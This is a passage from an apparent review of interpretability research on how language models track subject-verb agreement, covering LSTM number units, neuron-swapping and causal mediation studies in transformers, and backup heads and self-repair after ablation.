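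*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Italian, partly because the Italian version of the LSTM handled nesting better than the English one. In the control sentences, one dependency followed another, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boys knows". The network made almost no errors on these. Its main number unit returned to its resting level after "says" and then stored the number of "friend". This is good evidence that such units do more than store the number of the first noun in a sentence, a possibility that simpler tests don't rule out.

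On nested sentences, the Italian network did better than chance on the outer verb. It made more errors on the inner verb, and was wrong more than half the time when that verb was separated from its subject and the two subjects differed in number. A network that had lost the inner subject's number would be right about half the time, so the below-chance score suggests that this network used the outer subject's number, which the long-range unit still stored.

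The researchers then gave the same kinds of sentences to 61 Italian-speaking students, who read them word by word and reported any mistakes. Like the network, the students did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one, missing more agreement errors there. Separating the inner verb from its subject had increased the effect of mismatched subjects for the network, but it did not do so significantly for the students. The students also stayed above chance on the hardest sentences, though only just (p = 0.028). The researchers suggest that people might have a similar mechanism that can hold two grammatical numbers instead of one, but further experiments would have to test this.

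The account of the number units thus predicted a specific failure on sentences that were not used to develop it, which is a demanding test. However, the English LSTM where the units were first found fits the prediction less well. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) reports that this LSTM did fall below chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences. But on the shorter nested sentences it made errors on more than 20 per cent of outer verbs, which the long-range units should have prevented, and did better on the inner verbs. Transformers, which have no gated memory cells, also fell below chance on the inner verb in one of the conditions with mismatched subjects, so this failure alone does not identify the mechanism behind it.

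A single LSTM unit can store more than one grammatical number at a time. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on an artificial language with deeply nested sentences. In one LSTM, a single unit carried the numbers of three nouns at once. Just before each verb, the unit's activity separated singular from plural for the noun that the verb had to match, while smaller differences in activity preserved the numbers needed for later verbs. Ablating this unit reduced accuracy on several outer and middle verbs to about chance or below. No single ablation did this to the innermost verb, whose number many units stored redundantly. But none of the networks learned to handle deeper nesting than their training data contained.

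### How general the result is

For English, Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings recurred in networks with other random starting weights and settings, but they do not give counts. In their Italian study, they compared the existing network with 19 new ones that differed only in their starting weights. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit showed the same gating pattern. In seven of them, that unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs, instead of specialising in one.

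No single ablation brought any of the 20 Italian networks to chance. In the original Italian network, removing the most important unit reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects with a singular attractor, but only from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The researchers therefore removed the highest-ranked units together. For plural subjects, average accuracy reached chance after two removals and eventually fell to about 10 per cent. Accuracy stayed higher for singular subjects throughout, as expected if singular is the default in these networks too. A small group of gated units appears consistently across the networks, but only the English network depends almost entirely on one unit for each number.

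The same approach worked for gender. In "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective "basso" has to match "ragazzo", not "donna". Removing three units brought average accuracy on such sentences close to chance.

Engineers now rarely use LSTMs for language modelling, and Millière warns that early LSTM results do not carry over straightforwardly to newer architectures. One reason for caution is that LSTMs have gates. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that these lead a network to store a simple feature in one place, because each gate acts directly on the memory of a single unit. A transformer has no such gates and does not need to carry the subject's number from word to word, since an attention head can retrieve it from the subject when the model predicts the verb.

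Small groups of units also seem to matter less in transformers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablations in models including Llama and Mistral, covering a range of grammatical phenomena. Ablating the 1 per cent of units most closely linked to each phenomenon lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for randomly chosen units. That is a larger share of units than two units in the English LSTM, which make up only 0.15 per cent of the network. However, patching reveals a related split between short-range and long-range agreement in transformers.

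## Swapping neuron values in transformers

Lakretz and colleagues silenced units in an LSTM. Finlayson and colleagues worked with transformers and replaced one neuron's value at a time with the value it took when the subject's number was changed in the same sentence.

Causal mediation analysis, which is also used in medicine, separates direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a language model as mediators to study gender bias. Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. The researchers then looked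 for the neurons and attention heads responsible for such changes.

### One swap, step by step

For agreement, the quantity of interest is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. "Right" always means right for the original sentence. The procedure for "The mother behind the car approves" has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The mother behind the car" and calculate the ratio.
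2. Change "mother" to "mothers", run the model again, and record the new ratio and the value of every neuron.
3. Go back to the original sentence and give one neuron its value from the second run, letting the later layers recompute.
4. Calculate the ratio again.

With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Run | "approves" | "approve" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.05 |
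| Subject changed to "mothers" | 0.0010 | 0.0200 | 20 |
| Original sentence, one neuron swapped | 0.0200 | 0.0011 | 0.055 |

total effect = 20 / 0.05 − 1 = 399

indirect effect of the neuron = 0.055 / 0.05 − 1 = 0.1

A positive indirect effect means the neuron's new value pushes the model towards "approve", as it should for a plural subject. A negative one means it pushes the model further towards "approves".

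Effects on a ratio multiply, so an effect of 0.1 is a larger share of 399 than it appears. If 63 neurons each raised the ratio by a tenth and acted independently, together they would raise it about 400-fold, which is the total effect. On the logarithmic scale of the agreement gap, this neuron accounts for about one sixty-third of the total effect.

In these experiments, "neuron" means one entry in the residual stream after a given layer, rather than a unit inside an MLP. The smaller version of BERT has 768 such neurons in a word's initial embedding and 768 after each of its 12 layers, for a total of 9,984.

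### Two layer profiles

Finlayson and colleagues used 300 sentence beginnings for each of six structures. In two structures, the verb directly follows its subject, either in a simple sentence ("The athlete confuses") or inside a relative clause ("The friend that the lawyers like"). In the other four, one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, as well as Transformer-XL, which can use a longer stretch of preceding text, and XLNet, which learns by predicting words in many different orders.

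Total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. Intervening nouns reduced them, while adverbs increased them, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Larger models did not consistently have larger total effects, although they usually choose the right verb more often. A few sentences with extreme values can dominate an average of ratios, so total effects are weak evidence of how well each model has learned the rule.

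The researchers then took the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, these effects followed one of two profiles:

- When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects kept growing towards the last layers.
- When anything separated them, the effects peaked at the very beginning and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end.

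A single adverb was enough to produce the second profile. Neither profile appeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, where the effects were tiny after the beginning of the network. XLNet had roughly the same profile for all structures, and its effects also fell to zero in the last layer.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. They suggest that XLNet did not develop a separate mechanism for adjacent words because it was trained on different word orders. They also compare the two profiles with the LSTM's short-range and long-range units, but the two distinctions do not match exactly. The LSTM's short-range units still help after "the boy probably", whereas in GPT-2 "probably" would already produce the profile for separated words.

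In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons in each layer had smaller effects, and the peaks spanned more layers. The researchers take this to mean that larger models spread agreement over more neurons. Part of the difference in effect size could come from the method, which averages over the top 5 per cent of neurons in a layer, or 38 neurons in GPT-2 Small and 80 in GPT-2 XL. If the same number of neurons mattered in both models, averaging over 80 would give a lower figure.

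A model can have similar profiles for two structures without using the same neurons for both. XLNet had the most uniform profile across structures, yet the structures shared fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other models. In one late layer of GPT-2 Medium, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of their top neurons, although this was the layer that best matched the researchers' prediction.

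### Swapping neurons together

A single-neuron effect doesn't show how many neurons a model needs. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) therefore ranked the neurons by their indirect effects and swapped the top batch, then the top two batches together, and so on until they had swapped every neuron. Swapping all of them has the same effect as changing the subject, so the last measurement equals the total effect. A batch was about 1 per cent of the neurons in BERT models and 0.5 per cent in GPT-2 and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word.

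For simple English sentences, the results were:

| Model | Neurons needed to reach the total effect | Neurons swapped when the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-2 | 17.5% | 25.0% |

The difference between BERT and GPT-2 is hard to interpret. The total effect is often about a hundred times smaller in BERT-type models, so fewer neurons may be enough to match it. BERT also reached its total effect with the first batch, so the true share of neurons needed could be below 1 per cent.

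The figures also do not give the smallest set of neurons that would be enough. Swapping every entry in the subject's initial code is equivalent to changing the word itself, and those entries make up only 4 per cent of GPT-2's neurons. GPT-2 needed 17.5 per cent because the researchers added neurons in order of their individual effects, and neurons with strong individual effects may repeat one another's information. For example, the same entry in two neighbouring layers counts as two neurons.

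In sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, almost every added batch of neurons increased the effect in XGLM. Mueller and colleagues conclude that information for long-range agreement is spread across most of the model's neurons. But 4 per cent of the neurons would be enough here too, for the same reason. The near-steady rise shows that very many neurons have some influence, but not that all of them are necessary.

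On simple sentences, the effect rose well above the total effect and then fell as the researchers swapped the remaining neurons. A few neurons therefore strongly favour the right verb form, and many more weakly favour the wrong one. For example, if 50 neurons each raised the ratio by 12 per cent and 500 others each lowered it by 1 per cent, swapping only the 50 would multiply the ratio by 289, while swapping all 550 would multiply it by only 1.9. Multilingual BERT showed an extreme version of this pattern, with a peak of about 340 and a total effect near zero.

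Mueller and colleagues suggest that the opposing neurons may specialise in other things, such as which words often occur together, and that tests of a model's answers underestimate its sensitivity to grammar. However, the peak occurs when some neurons have values for a singular subject and others have values for a plural one. This mixture never occurs in normal use, so the peak may exaggerate what the supporting neurons normally do. In either case, an explanation that listed only the supporting neurons would predict too strong a preference for the right verb.

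The top neurons seem to be involved in agreement in particular. In multilingual BERT and XGLM, they hardly overlapped with the neurons for common word pairs ("coaxial cable") or typical properties ("red apple"). But some of the top neurons differed when the nouns and verbs were replaced with shorter, more common ones, so part of what they encode may be specific to particular words.

### One mechanism or two

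Mueller and colleagues also found two layer profiles in BERT-type models and XGLM, across English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They caution that this does not show how many mechanisms there are, because a model could represent agreement in one way but use that information differently to predict the next word, depending on the sentence.

Where the researchers swapped the neurons may explain part of the difference. Vig and colleagues swapped neurons at the word they had changed. Finlayson and colleagues followed their method but do not specify the position. If they also made their swaps at the subject, GPT-2's design would make the two profiles differ in the last layer. After "The athlete", the model predicts the verb at "athlete", so a last-layer neuron there directly affects the prediction. After "The mother behind the car", it predicts the verb at "car". A last-layer neuron at "mother"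 cannot affect that prediction, whatever mechanism the model uses, because no later attention head can move the information to "car".

This would explain why a single adverb makes such a difference. It would also fit XLNet's uniform profile, since XLNet makes each prediction at a separate placeholder for the missing word. But it can't be the full explanation, because BERT also predicts the verb at a separate position and still has two profiles.

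More direct evidence comes from Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They looked for directions in BERT's activations that separate singular subjects from plural ones, and found eight, in a space of 768 dimensions. They then changed each activation h along these directions:

new h = h − α × (the part of h that lies along the eight directions)

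Setting α to 1 erases information about number, and setting it to 2 produces its mirror image. The effects were largest when α was 5, which puts the activation four times as far on the opposite side as it was on the original one. BERT originally chose the right verb in 91.7 per cent of sentences, but with this change applied to every word at layer 8, it chose the wrong one in 84.6 per cent. Applying the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, so the directions seem to be specific to number.

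The location of the information about grammatical number changed from layer to layer. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", changing the activations only at the subject brought accuracy close to zero in the layers up to the sixth. In the last layer, changing them only at the position of the missing verb reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent. This suggests a single representation of number that moves from the subject to the verb, though the last layer required new directions.

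Several words can also carry the subject's number at once. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is singular too, and changing only the subject in the early layers had no effect. A swap at the subject would therefore make BERT seem not to use the subject's number, when the model could be getting the same information from another word.

### Units shared between kinds of agreement

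If a model has a general notion of agreement, it might use the same units for different kinds of agreement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 67 grammatical phenomena from the BLiMP benchmark, which has 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, each pairing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 per cent of residual-stream units whose activation at the last token differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Repeating the selection on separate halves of the sentences gave sets of units that overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the phenomenon.

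The table shows the average overlap between the units for two different phenomena. Random selection would give 1 per cent.

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these dogs") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the dogs bark") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor ("the girl hurt herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

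The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category within language models. They found a similar pattern in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. In Gemma, a multilingual model, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar grammar.

The researchers tested whether the units matter by setting each phenomenon's units to zero. Accuracy on that phenomenon fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. The contrast with random units was much weaker when the researchers removed 5 per cent of units (15.17 points against 12.72) or when they used an average activation instead of zero.

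Shared units are not by themselves evidence of a shared rule. The method selects units that respond differently to correct and incorrect sentences, and such a unit may register an error after it occurs without helping the model choose the right word. Some of the overlap could also come from grammatical number. "These dog" and "the dogs barks" both mismatch singular and plural, so a unit that tracks number could respond to both even if the model applied separate rules.

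A control experiment adds to this doubt. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent. This is well below the overlaps of about 22 and 23 per cent in the table, but close to the 15.3 per cent for anaphors.

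Low overlap does not show that mechanisms are separate either. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency, and it occurs in many constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found an average overlap of only 13.2 per cent between different filler-gap tests. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) instead patched attention heads and found that the same few heads in Pythia 1B carried the information in seven filler-gap constructions. They found no shared mechanism for the contexts that allow the words "any" and "ever". The two studies used different models and sentences, but a search for units that respond to errors could easily miss a few shared heads.

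A stronger test would be to find the mechanism for one kind of agreement, intervene on it, and see whether another kind changes as predicted. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the units for each phenomenon and tested that same phenomenon, and they acknowledge that the shared units' role needs further causal work. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test across languages, checking whether an intervention developed in one language also works in others. In four models and fifteen languages, it found shared mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies. This is better evidence that a model reuses a mechanism for the same phenomenon in different languages, but it doesn't show whether different kinds of agreement share one.

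### What single swaps miss

Swapping one neuron at a time can make a simple code look complicated. Suppose a model stores the subject's number as a single value, the position along one direction in the residual stream, and all 768 entries contribute equally to it. Swapping one entry would then move that value only 1/768 of the way from singular to plural. With a total effect of 399, each entry would have an indirect effect of about 0.008, and the mechanism would appear to consist of 768 almost irrelevant neurons.

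Whether a mechanism counts as distributed depends partly on the choice of components. Hao and Linzen changed behaviour far more by moving activations along a few directions than earlier studies had by changing neurons. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses agreement along a single axis in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Some of its test sentences have scrambled openings, such as "There key near the boxes", to check that the axis follows the subject rather than a fixed position.

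Swapping can also miss a component that works the same way for singular and plural subjects. An attention head that attends to the subject will do so whether the subject is "mother" or "mothers", so swapping only its attention weights would change little, even if the head carries the subject's number to the verb. This might be why Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effects when they swapped attention in GPT-2 Small, while Yao and colleagues, who intervened on full heads, found a head in pythia-1b that carries the subject's number.

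Interactions between neurons cause further problems. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found that many neurons have nonlinear effects on a model's output, so one change does not reliably predict what a larger change, or several together, would do. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example of how changing one neuron at a time could miss two redundant neurons. Both activate a third neuron, whose response levels off once either is active.

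Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact arrangement in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, and each can still be detected. But if a model does contain such pairs, finding them may require searching through sets of components, and there are far too many possible sets to test them all.

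## Removing several components at once: duplicate encodings and backup heads

The two interchangeable heads in the earlier hypothetical example, either of which can hold the agreement gap at 3.0 alone, follow a simple formula:

gap = 3.0 × (a + b − ab)

Here a and b each equal 1 while the corresponding head works and 0 after it is ablated. Removing either head alone leaves the gap unchanged, but removing both reduces it by 3.0. The interaction between the heads is the reduction from removing both minus the sum of the reductions from removing each alone, which here is 3.0. It would be zero if each head added 1.5 to the gap regardless of the other.

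Even GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three to test. Restoring components can sometimes replace this search. If neither head carries the right number in a run, restoring one of them returns the gap to 3.0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) used this idea. Chen and colleagues showed that standard circuit searches can omit such "OR-like" paths, and recovered them by combining restoration with disruption. But restoration would not reveal a head that becomes active only when another fails, because that head has no signal to restore in an ordinary run.

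### Duplicate information in BERT

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for duplicate encodings of sentence structure in BERT. They used each word's depth, which is its distance from the top of the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The key to the cabinet works", the verb has depth 0, "key" has depth 1, and "cabinet" is deeper. They split the 768 numbers that BERT holds for each word after its fourth layer into two halves, and estimated how much information about depth each half contains, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They did the same for versions of BERT trained further to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

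| Model | First half | Second half | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sentence inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Measured separately, the halves of the original BERT contained a total of 4.8 nats of information. The whole contained 2.7, so the halves share about 2.1 nats.

This is good evidence of duplicate information but weak evidence of duplicate mechanisms. A single signal spread evenly over all 768 numbers would also be readable from either half. Both halves also presumably encode the word's identity, which partly predicts its depth, since "the" is rarely near the top of a tree.

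Duplicate information can mislead an experimenter about what a model uses. A common test starts with a probe, a small network trained to read a property, such as a word's depth in the syntax tree, from a model's activations. The experimenter adjusts the activations until the probe reads a different sentence structure, then checks whether the model's answer changes. If the activations contain two copies of the structure, the probe may read a different copy from the one the model uses. The adjustment then alters only the probe's copy, so the model's answer stays the same and the model seems not to use syntax.

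Tucker and colleagues dealt with duplicate encodings by training probes with dropout, which blanks out a random share of the inputs at each training step, so a probe cannot rely on a single copy that may be missing. They tested the probes on sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ... tall", where BERT has to fill the gap. "Was" fits if "the dog" begins a new clause, and "were" fits if the man saw that the girl and the dog were both tall, so the verb depends on the sentence's structure.

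Changing the structure using ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's choice. Changing it using probes with 40 per cent dropout had a much larger effect, in the expected direction. The contrast was similar in the question-answering model, where earlier work had found no causal use of syntax.

Dropout probes alter more of the activations, so part of the larger effect might come from a larger disturbance. But a disturbance alone would not explain why using the probes to insert the correct structure improved the model's answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where agreement decides the answer. The inference models barely responded to any of the probes. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that these models use syntax, although a probe can never rule this out.

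### A search for one agreement circuit

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) provide more direct evidence on agreement in GPT-2. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, they searched each attention and MLP block for a small set of neurons that computes the subject's number. Their method switches neurons on and off until the block's output points in different directions for singular and plural subjects. They then ablated the set and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb, "is" or "are".

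In GPT-2 Small, ablating the set in the sixth layer's attention block substantially reduced accuracy both on sentences with one distracting noun and on new sentences with two. Ablating random sets of the same size did not reduce it. In GPT-2 Medium, the same search found no set whose removal reduced accuracy much. It dropped slightly for the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18 and very little elsewhere. The researchers suggest that several circuits in different blocks might compute the subject's number redundantly.

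Removing the sets in layers 7 and 18 together would test this suggestion. Until that is done, it remains possible that the search failed, and Lepori and colleagues warn that their method cannot prove that a computation is absent. The agreement gap could also have shrunk by too little to change accuracy.

Another of their experiments suggests that the redundancy is limited. In both models, they found neurons in an early MLP that register whether a noun is singular or plural. They had searched for these neurons at the distracting noun, but ablating them reduced subject-verb agreement accuracy nearly to chance. Any alternative ways GPT-2 Medium has of carrying the subject's number to the verb seem to depend on this same early step.

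### Backup heads for names

The best-documented case of components that replace one another comes from Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this information to steer three heads, called name movers, away from "John", so that they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

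As with agreement, the measure is a difference in log probability, here between the two names. Wang and colleagues expected that removing all three name movers would make the model fail the task, but the difference fell by only 5 per cent. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment, it fell by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, which means the right name went from being about 13 times as likely as the wrong one to about 10 times as likely.

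After the removal, other heads contributed more. Wang and colleagues called the eight that then had the largest influence backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two favour "John".

Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed. To test whether this increase matters, they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their intact-model values. This lowered the margin by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

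Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups result from dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training and could therefore favor developing replacements. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for backups, although it could still contribute to them in GPT-2.

A simpler possibility is that the backups have ordinary functions of their own. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the input that the main heads normally receive, the backups started copying names. This suggests that several heads can do the task, and the later ones do less of it when an earlier one has already done it. On this view, the heads look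 redundant partly because the test uses one narrow kind of sentence. Similarly, the LSTM's number units could replace one another on easy sentences but not on hard ones.

### Self-repair in other tasks

McGrath and colleagues studied the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is removed and everything after it recomputes. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also depend on the removed output.

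In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less when the attention heads promoting that answer were ablated. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

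The second effect looks like repair even though no component takes over the ablated one's job. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a token's score and a later one that reacts by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x.

Both kinds of compensation occur when GPT-2 Small loses its name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), some heads normally reduce the score of a name that the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers, these heads attend less to the name and suppress it less. The backup heads have no large negative effect in the intact model but begin to support the right name after the ablation. In the same paper, altering the signal for the right name in the input to these heads explained only part of the backup effect.

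To see how common self-repair is, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models while the models processed ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

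Part of the repair came from a source that has nothing to do with backups. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger:

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

where r is the old divisor over the new one. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. On average, Rushing and Nanda found that it offset roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers, a figure they treat as only a rough guide.

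Rescaling should matter less for agreement, because it multiplies the scores of "is" and "are" by the same factor. An r of 1.02 would raise an agreement gap of 3.0 by only 0.06. Nor can rescaling explain most of the name result, which is also based on a difference between two scores. When Gong and colleagues blocked rescaling, the backups' ablation effects still grew about 80 per cent as much as they had with it.

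Some of the remaining repair came from small groups of neurons that normally lower the correct token's score and do so less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts, so those that compensate in one sentence would be poor predictors of those that compensate in another. In one smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most repair.

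### Finding heads that seem irrelevant

Rather than test every combination of heads, Gong and colleagues start from a known set of main heads and ask what becomes important without it. Their score for each remaining head is

score = effect of ablating the head once the main heads are gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

The effect is the size of the change across all possible next tokens, weighted toward likely ones, so the method doesn't require a known right answer. Subtracting the second term excludes heads that were important all along.

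They tested whether this score could identify the eight documented backups among the 141 heads that remain in GPT-2 Small after the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5 per cent.

The researchers found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model by a similar amount. When each of these was used as the starting set, recovery averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to any damage of that size.

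Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of each head in the intact model can be insufficient. In the two-head example at the start of this section, the gap does not depend on b while a is 1, so neither ablating the second head nor changing it slightly affects the gap. A head that the model never uses can have the same activation and the same two zero effects, so no score based on these three measurements can distinguish it from the second head. But once the first head is removed, the gap becomes 3.0 × b and depends entirely on the second head.

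The proof shows that such cases are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common. The name backups already contribute to the margin in the intact model, which may be why the older methods did somewhat better than guessing. The new method is also limited because it needs a set of main heads to start from. If two heads are perfect substitutes, like those in the opening example, single ablations won't identify either of them.

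The original list of backups may also be incomplete. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight highest-scoring heads, the margin fell by 0.90. It fell by 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups instead. Results for other tasks were weaker. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking of heads by score agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

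### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components which seem to compensate for an ablation push against the main ones all the time, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than activating anything. Earlier studies compared an intact model with an ablated one, and two points are not enough to tell whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to the ablation.

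To obtain more points, they varied the strength of a signal in four models that had to judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, Ahmad and colleagues' scale sets it to

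activation = 4 + 2λ

At a dose λ of 1, the neuron has its normal value of 6. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the false statement's value, as in ordinary patching. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of −2, which would insert a strong signal for the wrong verdict rather than remove the signal. Replacing an activation with its average can also correspond to different doses for different pairs.

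Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They describe the contribution with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of its connection to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive γ is a relay. For example, a component with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.6 contributes −0.4 in the intact model and 0.2 at the midpoint. It would look like a backup that had switched on, even though γ stayed the same.

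Of the 81 components the researchers tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not be typical, because they had selected components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at these doses. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the law holds only within the normal range of activations.

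They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small's name task. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Suppose a main head contributes 2.0 to an agreement gap of 3.0 and a second head contributes the other 1.0. If the second head responds proportionally, its contribution might be 2.6 minus 0.8 times the main head's contribution. If it is a true backup, its contribution would stay at 1.0 until the main head failed completely, then jump to 2.6. Ordinary ablation, which removes the main head's whole contribution, would leave a gap of 2.6 in both cases.

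| Main head | Proportional second head | Gap | Backup second head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (intact) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 (half strength) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 (removed) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The two cases differ only in the middle row. In both, removing the main head does 0.4 damage, removing the second head does 1.0, and removing both does 3.0, more than twice the sum. Joint damage that exceeds the sum of the separate damages, as Gong and colleagues found for names, is therefore not evidence that anything switched on. Their score isn't evidence of this either, because it would be equally high for both kinds of second head.

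The results at intermediate doses favour Ahmad and colleagues' proportional account. One of Gong and colleagues' experiments also fits it, as the backups' response grew gradually when they removed more of the name movers. But the straight lines are not decisive, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted them to averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be close to a straight line. Plotting each pair separately would show whether the response is gradual or abrupt.

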